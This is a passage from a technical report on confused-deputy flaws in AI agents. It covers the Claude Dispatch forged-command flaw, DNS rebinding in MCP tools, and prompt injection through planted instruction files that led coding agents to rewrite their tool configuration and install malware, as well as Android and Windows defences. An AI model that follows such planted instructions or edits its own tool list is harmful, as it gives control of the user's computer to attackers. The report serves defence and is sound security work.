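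The researchers reported no real attacks. In *Forever Security Showed a Browser Extension Could Use Claude Dispatch*, Duggan (2026) also notes that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people use Dispatch.

The claim about a second computer is credible because Dispatch is designed to carry instructions between devices. If it accepts a forged instruction on one machine, it would need an additional check to reject the same instruction on another. A test with two machines could have shown whether such a check existed.

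The work laptop case also requires someone to sign in to a personal Claude account on both their home and work computers, with Dispatch turned on. An extension on the home computer could then send commands to a machine that holds the employer's source code and passwords. The researchers say they have seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch on their customers' work computers, but they do not say how many. Forever Security sells endpoint security, which protects such machines, so it benefits if employers worry about this. Still, the arrangement is easy to imagine, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* advises people who want to keep work and home separate to use two accounts.

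#### Remote Control and Cowork sessions

Remote Control lets a person continue a Claude Code session on their computer from a phone or a browser on another machine. Unlike Dispatch, it officially accepts instructions from claude.ai, so Weizman's claim is plausible without an undocumented route.

Anthropic has protected other parts of the connection. The computer makes only outgoing connections to Anthropic's servers to check for work, so a stranger on the internet cannot contact it directly. The user has to start Remote Control or set it to start automatically. A project's settings file can turn automatic connection off but not on, so a downloaded project cannot enable remote access for everyone who opens it. None of these measures would distinguish the user's message from one that an extension sent through the same web page.

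Since 6 October, new Cowork tasks on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on the company's servers. Code that Claude runs for these tasks would normally run there too, rather than on the user's computer. But Claude can still reach the computer through the desktop application to read connected folders, use local tool servers, or click and type on the screen.

A cloud session can use those folders only if the person started it on the desktop or it is a scheduled task. This limits what an extension could do by starting a new session on the website. However, people can continue a desktop session from the web while the desktop application is open, so where a session began is weak evidence about who sent its latest message.

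### Anthropic's response and the position in December

Forever Security reported the flaw in May, two months after Dispatch appeared. The dates of the private exchanges in this table come from the researchers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Forever Security reports the flaw |
| 19 May | Anthropic accepts the report as valid, but closes it as a duplicate of an issue it had found internally |
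| 13 October | Anthropic tells the researchers it will retire Dispatch, with the end of October as its target |
| 30 October | Anthropic's help page says Dispatch is closed to new users and existing users can continue "for now" |
| 4 November | Forever Security publishes its findings and says the flaw is still exploitable |
| 2 December | Anthropic's guide still describes Dispatch as a working feature |

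Closing the report as a duplicate implies that Anthropic already knew about the problem in May, but on 23 August it was still offering Dispatch in beta to everyone on its Pro and Max plans. Anthropic may have made fixes the researchers did not see, but they said in November that the attack still worked.

Anthropic's documentation listed Dispatch only for Pro and Max plans, but Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* reports that it appeared in Claude Desktop on a Team plan on 10 September. Harmonic Security, which sells security software, found no documented way for administrators to turn it off. If other Team plans also had Dispatch, employers could not avoid the risk just by keeping personal accounts off work computers.

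Anthropic's private statement and its public pages may be consistent. Closing Dispatch to new users could be the first stage of retiring it, and the company may have missed its October target. By 30 October, Anthropic was directing people who could not see Dispatch to Cowork in the cloud. But it did not mention a retirement in its release notes up to 12 November, and Duggan found no further statement from the company.

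The December guide is the latest evidence, but it may be out of date. It says Dispatch requires a Pro, Max or Ultra plan, but does not mention that new users cannot join, or any retirement or repair. Some existing users probably still had Dispatch in early December. It is unknown whether the attack still worked by then, since the researchers' last public statement about it was a month old.

The researchers recommend that people who still have cross-device Dispatch turn it off if they do not need it, and otherwise review how they pair, approve and remove devices. On its help page, Anthropic advises people to know how to disconnect quickly before they turn Dispatch on, but The Hacker News points out that the page does not explain how.

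### The case for remote control

Turning off remote control would remove the risk, but people have good reasons to want it. A long task may need files that are only on the desktop, and the user may not want to sit at the computer until it finishes. Anthropic's examples include asking Claude from a phone to summarise a local spreadsheet or organise a folder. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) adds that Claude can use the desktop's browser and programming tools, which a phone would not normally have.

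In Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, Armmand Hosseini of the company Ramp describes starting a dashboard on a laptop and continuing on a phone while waiting for luggage. Anthropic chose this example to promote Cowork, so it does not show how well the features usually work. In an independent test by MacStories, Dispatch could find the requested files but could not do much with them, though the reviewer thought it showed promise.

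These uses make some obvious protections impractical. Accepting approvals only on Claude Desktop's own screen would prevent an extension on a web page from supplying them, but it would also prevent a travelling user from approving commands. Requiring a password before every command would protect better against a stolen session, but a task with dozens of commands would then need constant attention. Cloud sessions avoid part of the problem because they continue when the computer is off and can do some tasks without access to it. They cannot replace remote control when a task needs a file or program that exists only on the desktop.

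### What would show that a person asked?

A desktop program cannot detect a user who is elsewhere, so it needs better evidence from the device they are using. Anthropic's Trusted Devices setting already provides such evidence for Remote Control. Each browser, phone or desktop application must first enrol its own credential, and can do so only shortly after a full sign-in. The sign-in must also be no more than 18 hours old. Users can renew it with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey (a credential that lets them sign in without a password).

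Anthropic says this setting ties access to a known device and recent authentication, "not just a signed-in account", a distinction close to Weizman's objection to Dispatch. The company introduced the setting for Team and Enterprise plans on 25 June and has since extended it to individuals, but it is still in beta and off by default. It covers Remote Control and Cowork's access to the computer, and its documentation does not mention Dispatch.

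Trusted Devices would be most useful for the work laptop. If the person had not enrolled their home browser, an extension in it could not steer a Remote Control session at work. Trusted Devices would help less if the person had enrolled that browser, because the extension's messages could appear to come from a known device with recent authentication for up to 18 hours after a sign-in. The documentation does not describe a fingerprint check for each command.

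Only someone signed in to the account that started a session of Copilot, GitHub's programming agent, can control that session remotely. This blocks other accounts but does not by itself distinguish the account's owner from a script using the owner's session. GitHub's *Limit remote control to managed devices* (2026) describes a setting that lets organisations choose which computers can host remotely controlled sessions. The setting could protect a work laptop by blocking remote control altogether, but it would not identify who wrote a command on a computer where remote control is allowed.

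The desktop program would need an approval that names the particular action and comes from somewhere the requesting program cannot control to establish that a person wanted it. For a request from a browser, the approval could come from the person's phone. Anthropic already sends notifications to people's phones when Claude needs their approval, and a browser extension on a computer cannot ordinarily press a button in a phone app. The phone would have to be the only place to approve the action, because an extension could press the same button on claude.ai. The person would also have to understand the action well enough to refuse a bad one.

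Prompt injection is possible even when the request from the phone is genuine, because the Dispatch agent may read malicious content as it works. The desktop program would therefore also need a record linking each command to the original request and to the text that influenced the command.

Scheduled tasks make a recent sign-in less useful as evidence. A person can ask Claude once to check their email every morning, and Claude will do so even if they are asleep. Since nobody may be available to confirm the request when the task runs, the program would need a lasting record, protected against changes, of what the person approved and how often it may run.

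## Local tool servers that do not check which program is calling

The extension in the Dispatch attack had to send its commands through Anthropic's servers. Some local programs could be reached more directly, because they listened for messages on the user's computer and acted on any they received. Their developers had assumed that only the user's own software could contact these programs.

### Why a local address seemed private

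Every computer has a loopback address, usually called localhost, that it uses to connect to itself. Other computers, even those on the same network, cannot connect directly to a server that listens only on that address, so many developers saw no need for a password.

The local server runs on the same machine as the user's browser, which runs code from every site they visit. The browser normally stops a page at one origin from reading a reply from another, but it still sends some of the page's requests to other origins. If the local server acts on a request as soon as it arrives, an attacker doesn't need to see the reply. This attack is called cross-site request forgery, and it is an old problem for ordinary websites. Other local programs can also contact the server, without any of the browser's restrictions.

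Domain Name System (DNS) rebinding lets the page read the reply too. A browser uses DNS to look up the address for a site's name. An attacker who owns a name can point it first at their own website and later at the loopback address. The browser determines the origin from the name, which has not changed, so it treats the local server as part of the attacker's site.

### The MCP Inspector

Developers use the MCP Inspector, an official tool, to test MCP servers. It consists of a browser page and a proxy, a local program that connects the page to the server under test. The proxy can also start that server, so it must be able to run commands on the developer's computer.

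Before version 0.14.1, the MCP Inspector's proxy did not check that a request came from the Inspector's own page. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) showed that any website a developer visited could make the proxy run any command. *CVE-2025-49596* (OSV, 2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10. Tenable, a security company that also investigated the flaw, counted over 38,000 downloads of the Inspector a week. Some developers may not have known the Inspector was running, because a standard command in MCP's Python kit started it automatically.

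The proxy used the developer's account to run a command chosen by the website, and it required no evidence that the request came from the developer. Unlike the calendar attack, this one needed no language model. The proxy was a conventional confused deputy, a kind that programmers can repair.

Browser makers share some of the blame. Lumelsky's attack used a special address that leads to the local machine but that browsers failed to treat as local. His employer, Oligo Security, had publicised that fault in 2024, and he wrote in June 2025 that Chromium (the software underlying Chrome) and Firefox still had it. Fixing it would not have stopped the attack, which he also got to work through DNS rebinding. Some developers had left their Inspector open to the internet, where an attacker could contact it without going through a browser.

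Another researcher told Anthropic about the problem on 26 March 2025, before Oligo did on 18 April. The public record appeared on 13 June.

#### A session token and two header checks

With Anthropic's repair, the proxy requires a session token, a secret that the Inspector's page must present. It also checks the Origin header and the Host header, which gives the name the browser was trying to reach. After DNS rebinding, the Host header still contains the attacker's domain name. Lumelsky says the repair completely closes the route from public websites.

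The token also makes the proxy safer from other local programs, which can forge both headers but do not know the token. But an attacker who gets a script into the client's own page could steal the token and send the proxy commands that look legitimate, as Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes. Anthropic had the same problem with scripts on claude.ai.

The token also grants access to the whole proxy rather than to a single command. In Hardy's example, this is like permission to run the compiler, with the user still choosing the output file.

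### The same omission in MCP's software kits

Most developers use a software development kit to receive HTTP messages instead of writing that code themselves, so a missing check in the kit can affect every server they build with it. The MCP specification already required servers to check the Origin header, but several kits either lacked checks against DNS rebinding or left them switched off.

NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the first of these faults, in the official TypeScript kit. The kit included protection against DNS rebinding, but developers had to turn it on. Similar advisories followed in 2026 for the Java kit (reproduced in Corgea's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability*), the official Go kit (OSV's *CVE-2026-34742*) and the official Rust kit (OSV's *CVE-2026-42559*). In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* described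 the same weakness in mcp-go, a separate kit for the Go language.

| Kit | Advisory published | Severity | First repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | December 2025 | 7.6 | 1.24.0 |
| Java | 2026 | Not given | 1.0.0 |
| Go (official) | April 2026 | 7.6 | 1.4.0 |
| Rust | May 2026 | 8.8 | 1.4.0 |
| mcp-go | August 2026 | High | 0.56.0 |

The Rust kit was scored on an older version of the scale than the TypeScript and Go kits, so it was not necessarily the most dangerous.

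These flaws were in one respect less serious than the Inspector's, whose proxy would run any command. The harm they could cause depended on the tools a server offered, according to RustSec, which publishes advisories for Rust software. A website could do little through a weather server but could run programs through a server like Desktop Commander. The TypeScript flaw also required a server that ran over HTTP without authentication, which MCP's guidance advises against.

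The mcp-go advisory says that servers exposed their tools "on the assumption that only local software could connect". The Java advisory says a web page could therefore call any tool as if it were an AI agent on the same computer. By August 2026, MCP developers had known about this mistake for more than a year. The repaired kits check callers by default, which is probably the most effective remedy, but a server stays vulnerable until its developer rebuilds it with the new version and the user installs the update.

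### OpenClaw's local gateway

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their messages, calendars and programming tools. A local program called the gateway controls it. By default, the gateway listened only on the loopback address and required a token or password.

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains how a website could take over the OpenClaw agent. A web page can open a WebSocket, a two-way connection, to a local program such as OpenClaw's gateway, and browsers don't stop the page from reading the replies. The gateway limited how often a caller could guess the password but exempted callers on the same machine, so Oasis's test page was able to make hundreds of guesses a second. The gateway also approved local callers that had the password as new devices without asking the user.

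The page could then give the agent instructions, read its logs and see which devices the person had connected to it. For a developer with typical connections, Oasis considers this equivalent to a full takeover of the computer.

Unlike the Inspector, which did not check its callers, OpenClaw had two reasonable checks, but it relaxed both for local connections, which its developers presumed to be friendly. OpenClaw's own advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) reproduces, calls the flaw "serious, but conditional", because the user had to open a malicious page and the attacker had to guess the password. That description is fair, since someone who used a long random token was much safer than someone who had made up a password. Oasis, which sells software for controlling what agents can access, obscures this distinction by warning about "any website". The OpenClaw team rated the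 flaw as high severity and released a fix within 24 hours.

### What each defence establishes

| Defence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Listening only on the loopback address | The connection came from this computer | Which program made it, and whether that program was acting for a website |
| Checking the Origin and Host headers | A browser's request came from a permitted site | Requests from other programs, which can supply any value |
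| A shared secret | The sender knows the secret | How the sender obtained it |
| A child-process connection | The request came from the program that started the server | Why that program sent it |
| A browser permission prompt | The person let a website contact local programs or devices | What the website then asks them to do |

Unlike the others, Chrome's prompt for local network access is enforced by the browser, so it can protect people whose tool servers check nothing. But Oasis Security (2026) found that in early 2026 the prompt did not cover WebSockets in Chrome or Microsoft's Edge, so it would not have warned OpenClaw's users. Safari had no such prompt, but it blocked these connections from secure pages under an older rule against mixing encrypted and unencrypted traffic. Google may have extended its prompt since then.

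MCP's guidance recommends that local servers using HTTP either require a token or use a channel that the operating system restricts, such as a Unix domain socket. Web pages cannot open such a socket, and the operating system can refuse programs running under other accounts. It would not normally refuse a malicious program running under the user's own account.

None of these defences identifies the originator, so a request that began with the malicious invoice would pass them all.

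### Who decides which program to start

A child-process connection avoids the weaknesses of the loopback address, and the TypeScript and Rust advisories confirm that the DNS rebinding flaws did not affect it. However, the client starts each local server by running a command listed in its configuration, so anyone who can change the configuration can run a program with the client's privileges.

The official MCP development kits take a command meant to start an MCP server and pass it to the operating system without checking that it does so. If the command does something else, the kit returns an error, but the command has already run. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a systemic vulnerability in MCP.

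This is harmless when the owner of the computer writes the configuration. OX Security found the problem mostly in web platforms that let their users add tool servers. One example was LangFlow, an IBM-owned program for building AI applications. OX found 915 copies on the public internet and reports that a visitor could add a server to one without logging in, and so run commands on the machine hosting it. Letta, a service for building agents, offered only network connections in its interface, but its servers also accepted requests to start a local program.

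These cases fit even the narrow definition of a confused deputy that Siu and colleagues use. The visitor had no permission to run programs on the platform's machine, but the platform did, and it used that permission on the visitor's behalf.

OX ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures. Of the ten affected products it listed, three had patches. Its estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations is less certain, because OX counted about 7,000 publicly accessible servers. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a scan from late that month that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet. If OX's estimate is right, such scans must miss most of the vulnerable installations.

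#### The maintainers' reply

OX asked Anthropic to change the kits, and Anthropic declined. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected", and that the rest of the company's position came from OX. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes a fuller statement to OX, in which Anthropic said this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, whose widely used kit builds on MCP's, also called the behaviour expected.

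That statement suits a programming tool that shows its user each change to a file, but not LangFlow, where someone other than the machine's owner added the server.

The maintainers make a better argument in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*. Once somebody runs a local server, it can do anything its account allows, so the kit cannot protect the client from a malicious one. The policy adds that this kind of connection "is not a sandbox". Before OX published, the maintainers had equated the child-process connection with "arbitrary local binary execution" in their meeting notes of 31 March, quoted by the security firm Cantina.

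OX wanted the kits to run only commands from a list the developer had approved in advance, or at least to make developers set an option that labels arbitrary commands as unsafe. The evidence for a list is mixed, because OX got round the one already in Flowise, a product it tested. A list of complete commands, including all their settings, would be harder to evade than Flowise's, which left users some choice. The labelled option would not stop anyone, but it would warn developers when they make the mistake, and it would be easy to add.

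A kit that has to start any program its developer asks for has no way to determine who chose the program. Tymshare's operating system had the same limitation. The maintainers are right that the application has to supply that information. But findings from OX, which sells a product that detects the mistake, show that many developers don't realise this, which is a good reason to build the warning into the kit. According to ITPro, Anthropic later updated its policy to advise caution with these connections but left responsibility with developers.

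#### Consent before installation

MCP's guidance requires client applications that install local servers with one click to show the complete command, warn that it will run code on the computer and wait for the person's approval. This rightly leaves the decision to the person, but few people can judge a command by reading it, and the command may not reveal what the program does. OX says it got a malicious test entry into nine of eleven MCP registries, the directories where people look for servers.

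The rule does not cover an AI agent that adds a server by editing the configuration file. OX found this problem in Windsurf, a programming editor with a built-in agent. Text from a website led the agent to add a server to the configuration, and Windsurf started it at once. By OX's account, the editor did not show the user what would change, so Anthropic's point about permission would not apply here either. In OX's description, the victim first visits a website and copies a prompt from it, although OX calls the attack "zero-click". OX says that Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI were also vulnerable, but that attacks on them needed some action by the user.

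### Instructions in the Downloads folder

Forever Security, the company behind the Dispatch disclosure, found a related attack on a customer's computer. Its *Markdown Is the New Executable* says that in October 2026 the company's software stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following an instruction file in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

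Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for instruction files in the folder where they start work. This is useful in a software project, where the file might explain how to run the tests. But a website can name a file and save it to Downloads without a click. Operating systems warn people before they run a downloaded program, but an instruction file is plain text, so no warning appears.

The file contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own configuration. Forever Security says this could lead the agent to install malware or give away its login token. A coding agent's configuration usually lists its tool servers, so an agent that can edit the configuration can register a new server. Forever Security reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, also reports that the planted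 file led Codex to install malware.

For this to work, someone has to start an agent in the Downloads folder, so Forever Security's claim that nobody has to make a mistake is slightly too strong. Starting an agent there may be common, though. The company says about half of its customers do it, perhaps because people ask agents to sort or convert files they have just downloaded.

The company also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file is working as designed. The design could still change. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude Code already asks people whether they trust a folder before it uses settings such as a list of tool servers, and Anthropic had issued three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files. But the article describes a newer attack that avoided the trust question by putting its instructions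 in a project's README, an ordinary text file that introduces the software. The agent read the README and ran the attacker's program without asking.

Asking the person to approve a folder is therefore weak protection when the agent treats any text it finds there as guidance, and weaker still in Downloads, where the file may arrive after the person has approved the folder. It would be more reliable to stop the agent from changing its own list of tool servers and have the client application show the person the exact command before adding a server. This would inconvenience developers who let agents set up their own tools, but they would see each new server before it started.

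## Android's call records and Windows' separate agent accounts

A tool server that checks headers and passwords relies on evidence supplied by the calling program. The operating system has better evidence because it started both programs and carries many of the messages between them. It could record which program called the other and block the requested action if the caller lacked permission for it.

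Researchers presented two such systems for Android at the USENIX Security conference in 2011. Android suited these systems because it gives each app its own permissions, whereas a program on Windows or Linux can traditionally do whatever its user's account allows. An Android app of that time could read the phone's location only if the user had approved this when installing the app. But apps could also send each other requests, so an app without a permission could request the action from an app that had it.

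Suppose a map app has permission to read the phone's location and a game does not. The game asks the map app to show where the phone is. The map app asks Android's location service, which checks the map app's permission and answers. The game has caused a lookup it could not have made itself, and the location service received no sign that the game was involved. In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues call this "permission re-delegation" and treat it as a special case of the confused deputy, in which the deputy's authority comes from a permission the user granted.

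### Fifteen flaws in Android's own apps

Felt and colleagues examined 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, 756 popular free apps and 100 popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it held permissions for sensitive resources and had a background component that any other app could contact. They found 320 apps (37%) at risk, including 11 of the 16 that came with Android.

An app at risk may still be safe, for example if it checks its callers. The researchers therefore traced paths through the code of the 11 built-in apps, from the open components to functions that require permission. They then tested these paths and built working attacks on 15 flaws in five apps. The Settings app would switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off for any app that sent it a request, because it did not check that the request came from its own buttons. Another app could make the Desk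 Clock sound an alarm and vibrate until the user stopped it.

All the attacks ran invisibly in the background, and the flaws were present on every Android 2.2 phone. The Android team confirmed and fixed several. Felt and colleagues think they missed other flaws because their tool could not follow every path. They did not search the other companies' apps in this way, so the 37% measures the share of apps that were exposed, not the share an attacker could misuse.

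### Reducing the deputy's permissions

Their remedy, IPC Inspection, takes its name from inter-process communication, the messages that programs on one device send each other. When a requester *R* sends a message to a deputy *D*, the deputy keeps only the permissions that both of them hold:

*P(D) after the message = P(D) before ∩ P(R)*

The requester's own permissions do not change. If the deputy then contacts a third app, the same rule applies with the deputy's reduced permissions, so the last app in a chain can do only what every app before it could do.

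In the map example, this works as follows:

1. The game sends its request to the map app.
2. Android finds that the game lacks the location permission, so it starts a second copy of the map app without that permission and delivers the request there.
3. The second copy asks for the location, and Android refuses.
4. The copy the person was already using keeps its access.

Android also records which app caused the reduction. Felt and colleagues suggest using this record to ask the user whether the game and the map app may use the location together, though they did not build that prompt for Android.

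The map app's developer does not have to do anything. The researchers wanted this because most developers are not security experts, and a confused deputy harms the user rather than itself. They rejected capabilities partly for the same reason, since a badly written deputy could use its own capability where it should have used the caller's. They also considered tracking data inside each app, much as Rajani and colleagues later proposed, but cited work in which this made programs more than ten times slower. IPC Inspection avoids that slowdown by treating everything a deputy does after receiving a message as done for the sender.

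The prototype stopped every attack the researchers had built. They did not measure its speed, but they argue that it adds no overhead when the requester already has the deputy's permissions. In their view, the main overhead is the memory and battery power used by second copies of apps, and they expected only one such copy at a time in most cases.

IPC Inspection would also require changes to legitimate apps. Beer Cloud, which finds bars that serve a particular beer, used another app to scan barcodes. It would need permission to use the camera, even though it never used the camera itself. Some apps, such as the built-in music player, cannot run as two copies because they keep track of something over time. Each message from a less privileged app would remove more of the music player's permissions until the player closed. To avoid this, its developer would have to accept requests only from apps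 with all of its permissions, so an app that merely recorded which songs had played would need four more. In a random sample of 20 apps, 11 offered services to other apps or used other apps' services, and might have needed such changes.

#### Why replies are exempt

IPC Inspection does not reduce an app's permissions when the app receives a reply to its own request. The map app therefore keeps its permissions after another app replies, although a malicious reply could influence what it does next. Felt and colleagues accept this risk because reducing permissions after replies would break too much. For example, Beer Cloud would lose location access as soon as the barcode scanner returned a result, and could no longer find nearby bars.

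The exemption would matter far more for AI agents, because most of the text they read arrives as a reply to a tool call. In the calendar attack, the calendar connector returned the stranger's instructions in reply to Claude's own request, so Claude would have kept its permission to run commands. Without the exemption, an agent could do very little after reading anything from a less privileged source.

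The rule looks more useful for Claude in Chrome. Felt and colleagues also built a version for an experimental browser, in which a message from one website reduces the permissions of the site that receives it. If the rule had applied to extensions, a message from a claude.ai page would have removed Claude in Chrome's access to the person's mail on another site. That would probably have stopped the attacks by Koi Security and LayerX, both of which began with such a message. The rule would also have broken any legitimate demonstration that needed the person's other accounts.

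### Passing the call chain along

Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, in *Quire*, leave the deputy's permissions alone and attach a record of the earlier callers to each request. With the game and the map app, the steps are:

1. The game calls the map app, and Android supplies the game's identity, which the game cannot forge.
2. The map app calls the location service. Quire adds a note to this request that the map app is acting on a call from the game.
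3. The location service checks both apps and refuses, because the game has no permission.

The result is the same as with IPC Inspection, but without a second copy of the map app. The map app can also leave the game out of the record and make the request in its own name, in which case the location service checks only the map app. This option resembles the system call that let Tymshare's compiler "switch hats".

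A deputy might have a good reason to make a request in its own name. The barcode scanner that Beer Cloud used already asked the person before it turned on the camera. With Quire, the scanner could request the camera in its own name once the person had agreed, so Beer Cloud would not need a camera permission. Dietz and colleagues criticise IPC Inspection for giving deputies no way to offer a safe version of a dangerous function.

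The system verifies the immediate caller, but an app can add false earlier callers to the record. Dietz and colleagues see little danger in this, because every app listed must have permission, so an extra name can only make a refusal more likely.

#### Demonstrations and measurements

Dietz and colleagues built two demonstrations but did not survey existing apps or report new flaws in them. The demonstrations also use signed statements. An app signs a statement by attaching a code that only it and a system service can compute, so other apps can ask the service whether the statement is genuine. In one demonstration, an advertisement ran as a separate app and could check that a click came from the touchscreen and not from an app trying to inflate its revenue.

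The other was a payment service called PayBuddy. A game signs a purchase order and gives it to the PayBuddy app, which asks the person to approve it. The phone's operating system then sends the order and the call chain to PayBuddy's server, using a key that apps cannot read. The server can verify which app wrote the order and that nobody changed it on the way, but it has to trust that the PayBuddy app asked the person.

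The researchers measured Quire on a Nexus One, a phone with a 1 GHz processor.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Recording the caller for one request | About 70 microseconds extra |
| Recording a chain of ten apps | About 1 millisecond extra |
| Signing a statement | 20 microseconds, plus 15 per kilobyte |
| Checking a signed statement | 556 microseconds, plus 96 per kilobyte |
| Sending the record with a secure network request | About 6 milliseconds extra on average |

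The first figure is a 21% slowdown, but that is for a request that does no other work. An agent's tool calls usually involve waiting for a model on a distant server, so users would hardly notice delays of this size.

#### What Quire leaves to developers

In the prototype, developers had to mark each function that should carry the record, then rebuild their apps. Felt and colleagues object that Quire therefore does not force anyone to comply. Dietz and colleagues say a production version would pass the record on automatically with every request between apps, but a deputy could still leave its caller out of the record.

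The faults in MCP's software kits support the position of Felt and colleagues, because optional protection did nothing for servers whose developers never switched it on. Still, a rule that developers cannot override would block useful services like the barcode scanner. A sensible compromise would be for the system to record the call chain automatically for every program, and to let a deputy drop it only by an explicit step that the system logs.

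Neither system stops two malicious apps from cooperating. Under IPC Inspection, a malicious deputy can save an attacker's request and carry it out later with its full permissions. Both systems can also miss information that a deputy obtained earlier for its own purposes, such as a location the map app had already stored.

*Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android*, a later paper that discusses both systems, points out that apps can also communicate over a local internet connection, which bypasses any monitor in the layer of Android that handles messages between apps. Local MCP servers that use HTTP communicate this way. Felt and colleagues wrote a rule for two-way connections that reduces the permissions of both sides, but their Android prototype acted only on Android's own messages. A call record for personal computers would also have to cover connections to the loopback address.

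### A separate account for the agent

Microsoft has taken a simpler approach, giving the agent its own account so that Windows can identify it. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced the design with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and works with files on the person's computer. Windows creates a standard account for the agent, and the person shares files with that account much as they would with a relative who uses the same computer.

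The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop and a limited view of what the person is doing. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent can ask for access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the person can choose to always allow access, decide each time the agent asks, or never allow it. The agent can also use applications installed for all users of the computer and folders that all users can access.

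In the invoice example, the local server ran under the person's account. If the agent has a separate account, Windows can deny it access to the Documents folder while still letting the person open the folder. A separate account also improves the log, but only in one respect.

| Why a file was opened | Account in the log, if shared | Account in the log, if separate |
|---|---|---|
| The person opened it | The person's | The person's |
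| The agent opened it at the person's request | The person's | The agent's |
| The agent opened it because of text in an invoice | The person's | The agent's |
| The agent opened it because of a forged request | The person's | The agent's |

An investigator could tell the agent's actions from the person's, and one agent's from another's. They could not identify the originator from the log, because its last three rows are identical.

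One of Microsoft's principles for later versions is that an agent must not have more permissions than the person who started it. This would protect the salary database in Siu and colleagues' example but not the calendar's owner. The agent account's stricter limits would have protected the owner better. If Desktop Commander had run in an agent workspace, the stranger's program would still have started, but Windows would have kept it out of most of the owner's profile, where many applications store passwords and settings. The program could still have copied the owner's documents if the agent had access to them.

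#### The registry of tool servers

Windows also has an "on-device registry" of local tool servers that agents may discover and use, which Microsoft calls "agent connectors". TechSpective's *Windows becoming operating system for AI agents* (2025) explains that calls to these connectors pass through a proxy in the operating system that handles identity, permissions, consent and logging. By default, Windows runs registered connectors inside the agent workspace and asks for the user's permission before an agent may use them.

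This moves the check on the caller out of each server's code, where developers had often omitted it. The benefit depends on all calls going through the proxy. A registered server that also listened on the loopback address could still receive requests from other programs, and a server that a client application starts from its own settings need not be in the registry. The proxy is also well placed to record which agent called which connector, the equivalent of the last link in Quire's chain. To trace a malicious invoice to its author, it would also need a record of what the model had read before the call.

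### What had shipped by late 2026

Microsoft released Copilot Actions and the agent workspace to members of its testing programme in November 2025. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. That month, Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced public previews of the registry and of built-in support for MCP. Microsoft's support page for the agent accounts, last updated in December 2025, still describes them as a preview.

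Microsoft has since finished the containment part. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, an October 2026 announcement, made a system of that name generally available. A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses a program may use, and Windows enforces the list from outside the program. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent may read the configuration of a company's live web server but not change it, even if it decides that a change would be the quickest way to finish its task. The same kind of rule could stop an agent from rewriting its own list of tool servers, as one did in the attack through the Downloads folder.

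These containers do not always involve a separate account. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main forms. Session isolation gives the agent its own account, and Windows attributes everything in the container to that account. Process isolation is faster but keeps the agent's code within the person's own environment, and Microsoft recommends it for coding agents, which need to respond quickly. For these agents, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says Windows can tag the processes an agent starts, so that a log can show the agent started them. The container can still refuse the agent access to a file, but a check on the account alone would not.

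In October 2026, Microsoft said Windows would "soon" let Entra, its identity service for organisations, help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that central policies for managing the containers were also still to come. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw already supported the containers by then, so Windows could restrict these agents, and Anthropic's Claude Code was among the products due to follow.

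### Applying both approaches to Dispatch

In the Dispatch attack, a browser extension sent a task through claude.ai, and Claude Desktop installed a program on the computer. A call chain on that computer would correctly show that Claude Desktop started the installation. Claude Desktop had permission to do so, so a check of the chain would succeed.

The chain starts at Claude Desktop because the task arrived over the internet. The operating system could add that the task came from Anthropic's servers, but the person's genuine tasks come from the same servers. Under IPC Inspection, somebody would have to decide which permissions those servers have. If they have none, Dispatch cannot do anything on the computer. If they have the person's permissions, the attack succeeds.

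Forever Security ran the browser and Claude Desktop on one machine, so the same operating system handled the request twice, first as web traffic leaving the browser and then as a message to Claude Desktop. The operating system had no straightforward way to match the two, because both connections would normally be encrypted and Anthropic's servers stood between them. Even a perfect match would trace the request only to the browser, which also sends whatever the person types. The operating system does not record an extension as a separate program with its own permissions, because the extension runs inside the browser.

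Quire can send its record from a phone to a server. Anthropic could use a similar record from the browser's computer to identify the device and program that submitted a task. This could help if an extension on a home computer tried to control a work laptop. Anthropic would then need to pass that evidence to the laptop in a form that Claude Desktop could verify, such as the signed records in the next section.

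A separate agent account would have limited the damage. The demonstration might still have worked, because it only opened Calculator, and agents can use applications available to everyone on the computer. A program that tried to steal files would have had more difficulty. If the person had set Windows to ask every time, the prompt would have appeared outside the web page, where the extension could not answer it as it had answered Claude's own prompts. But someone using Dispatch away from the computer could not answer it either, and might choose "Allow always" for that reason. The log would then attribute the installation to the agent, whether or not the person had asked for it.

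## Delegation tokens and signed payment mandates

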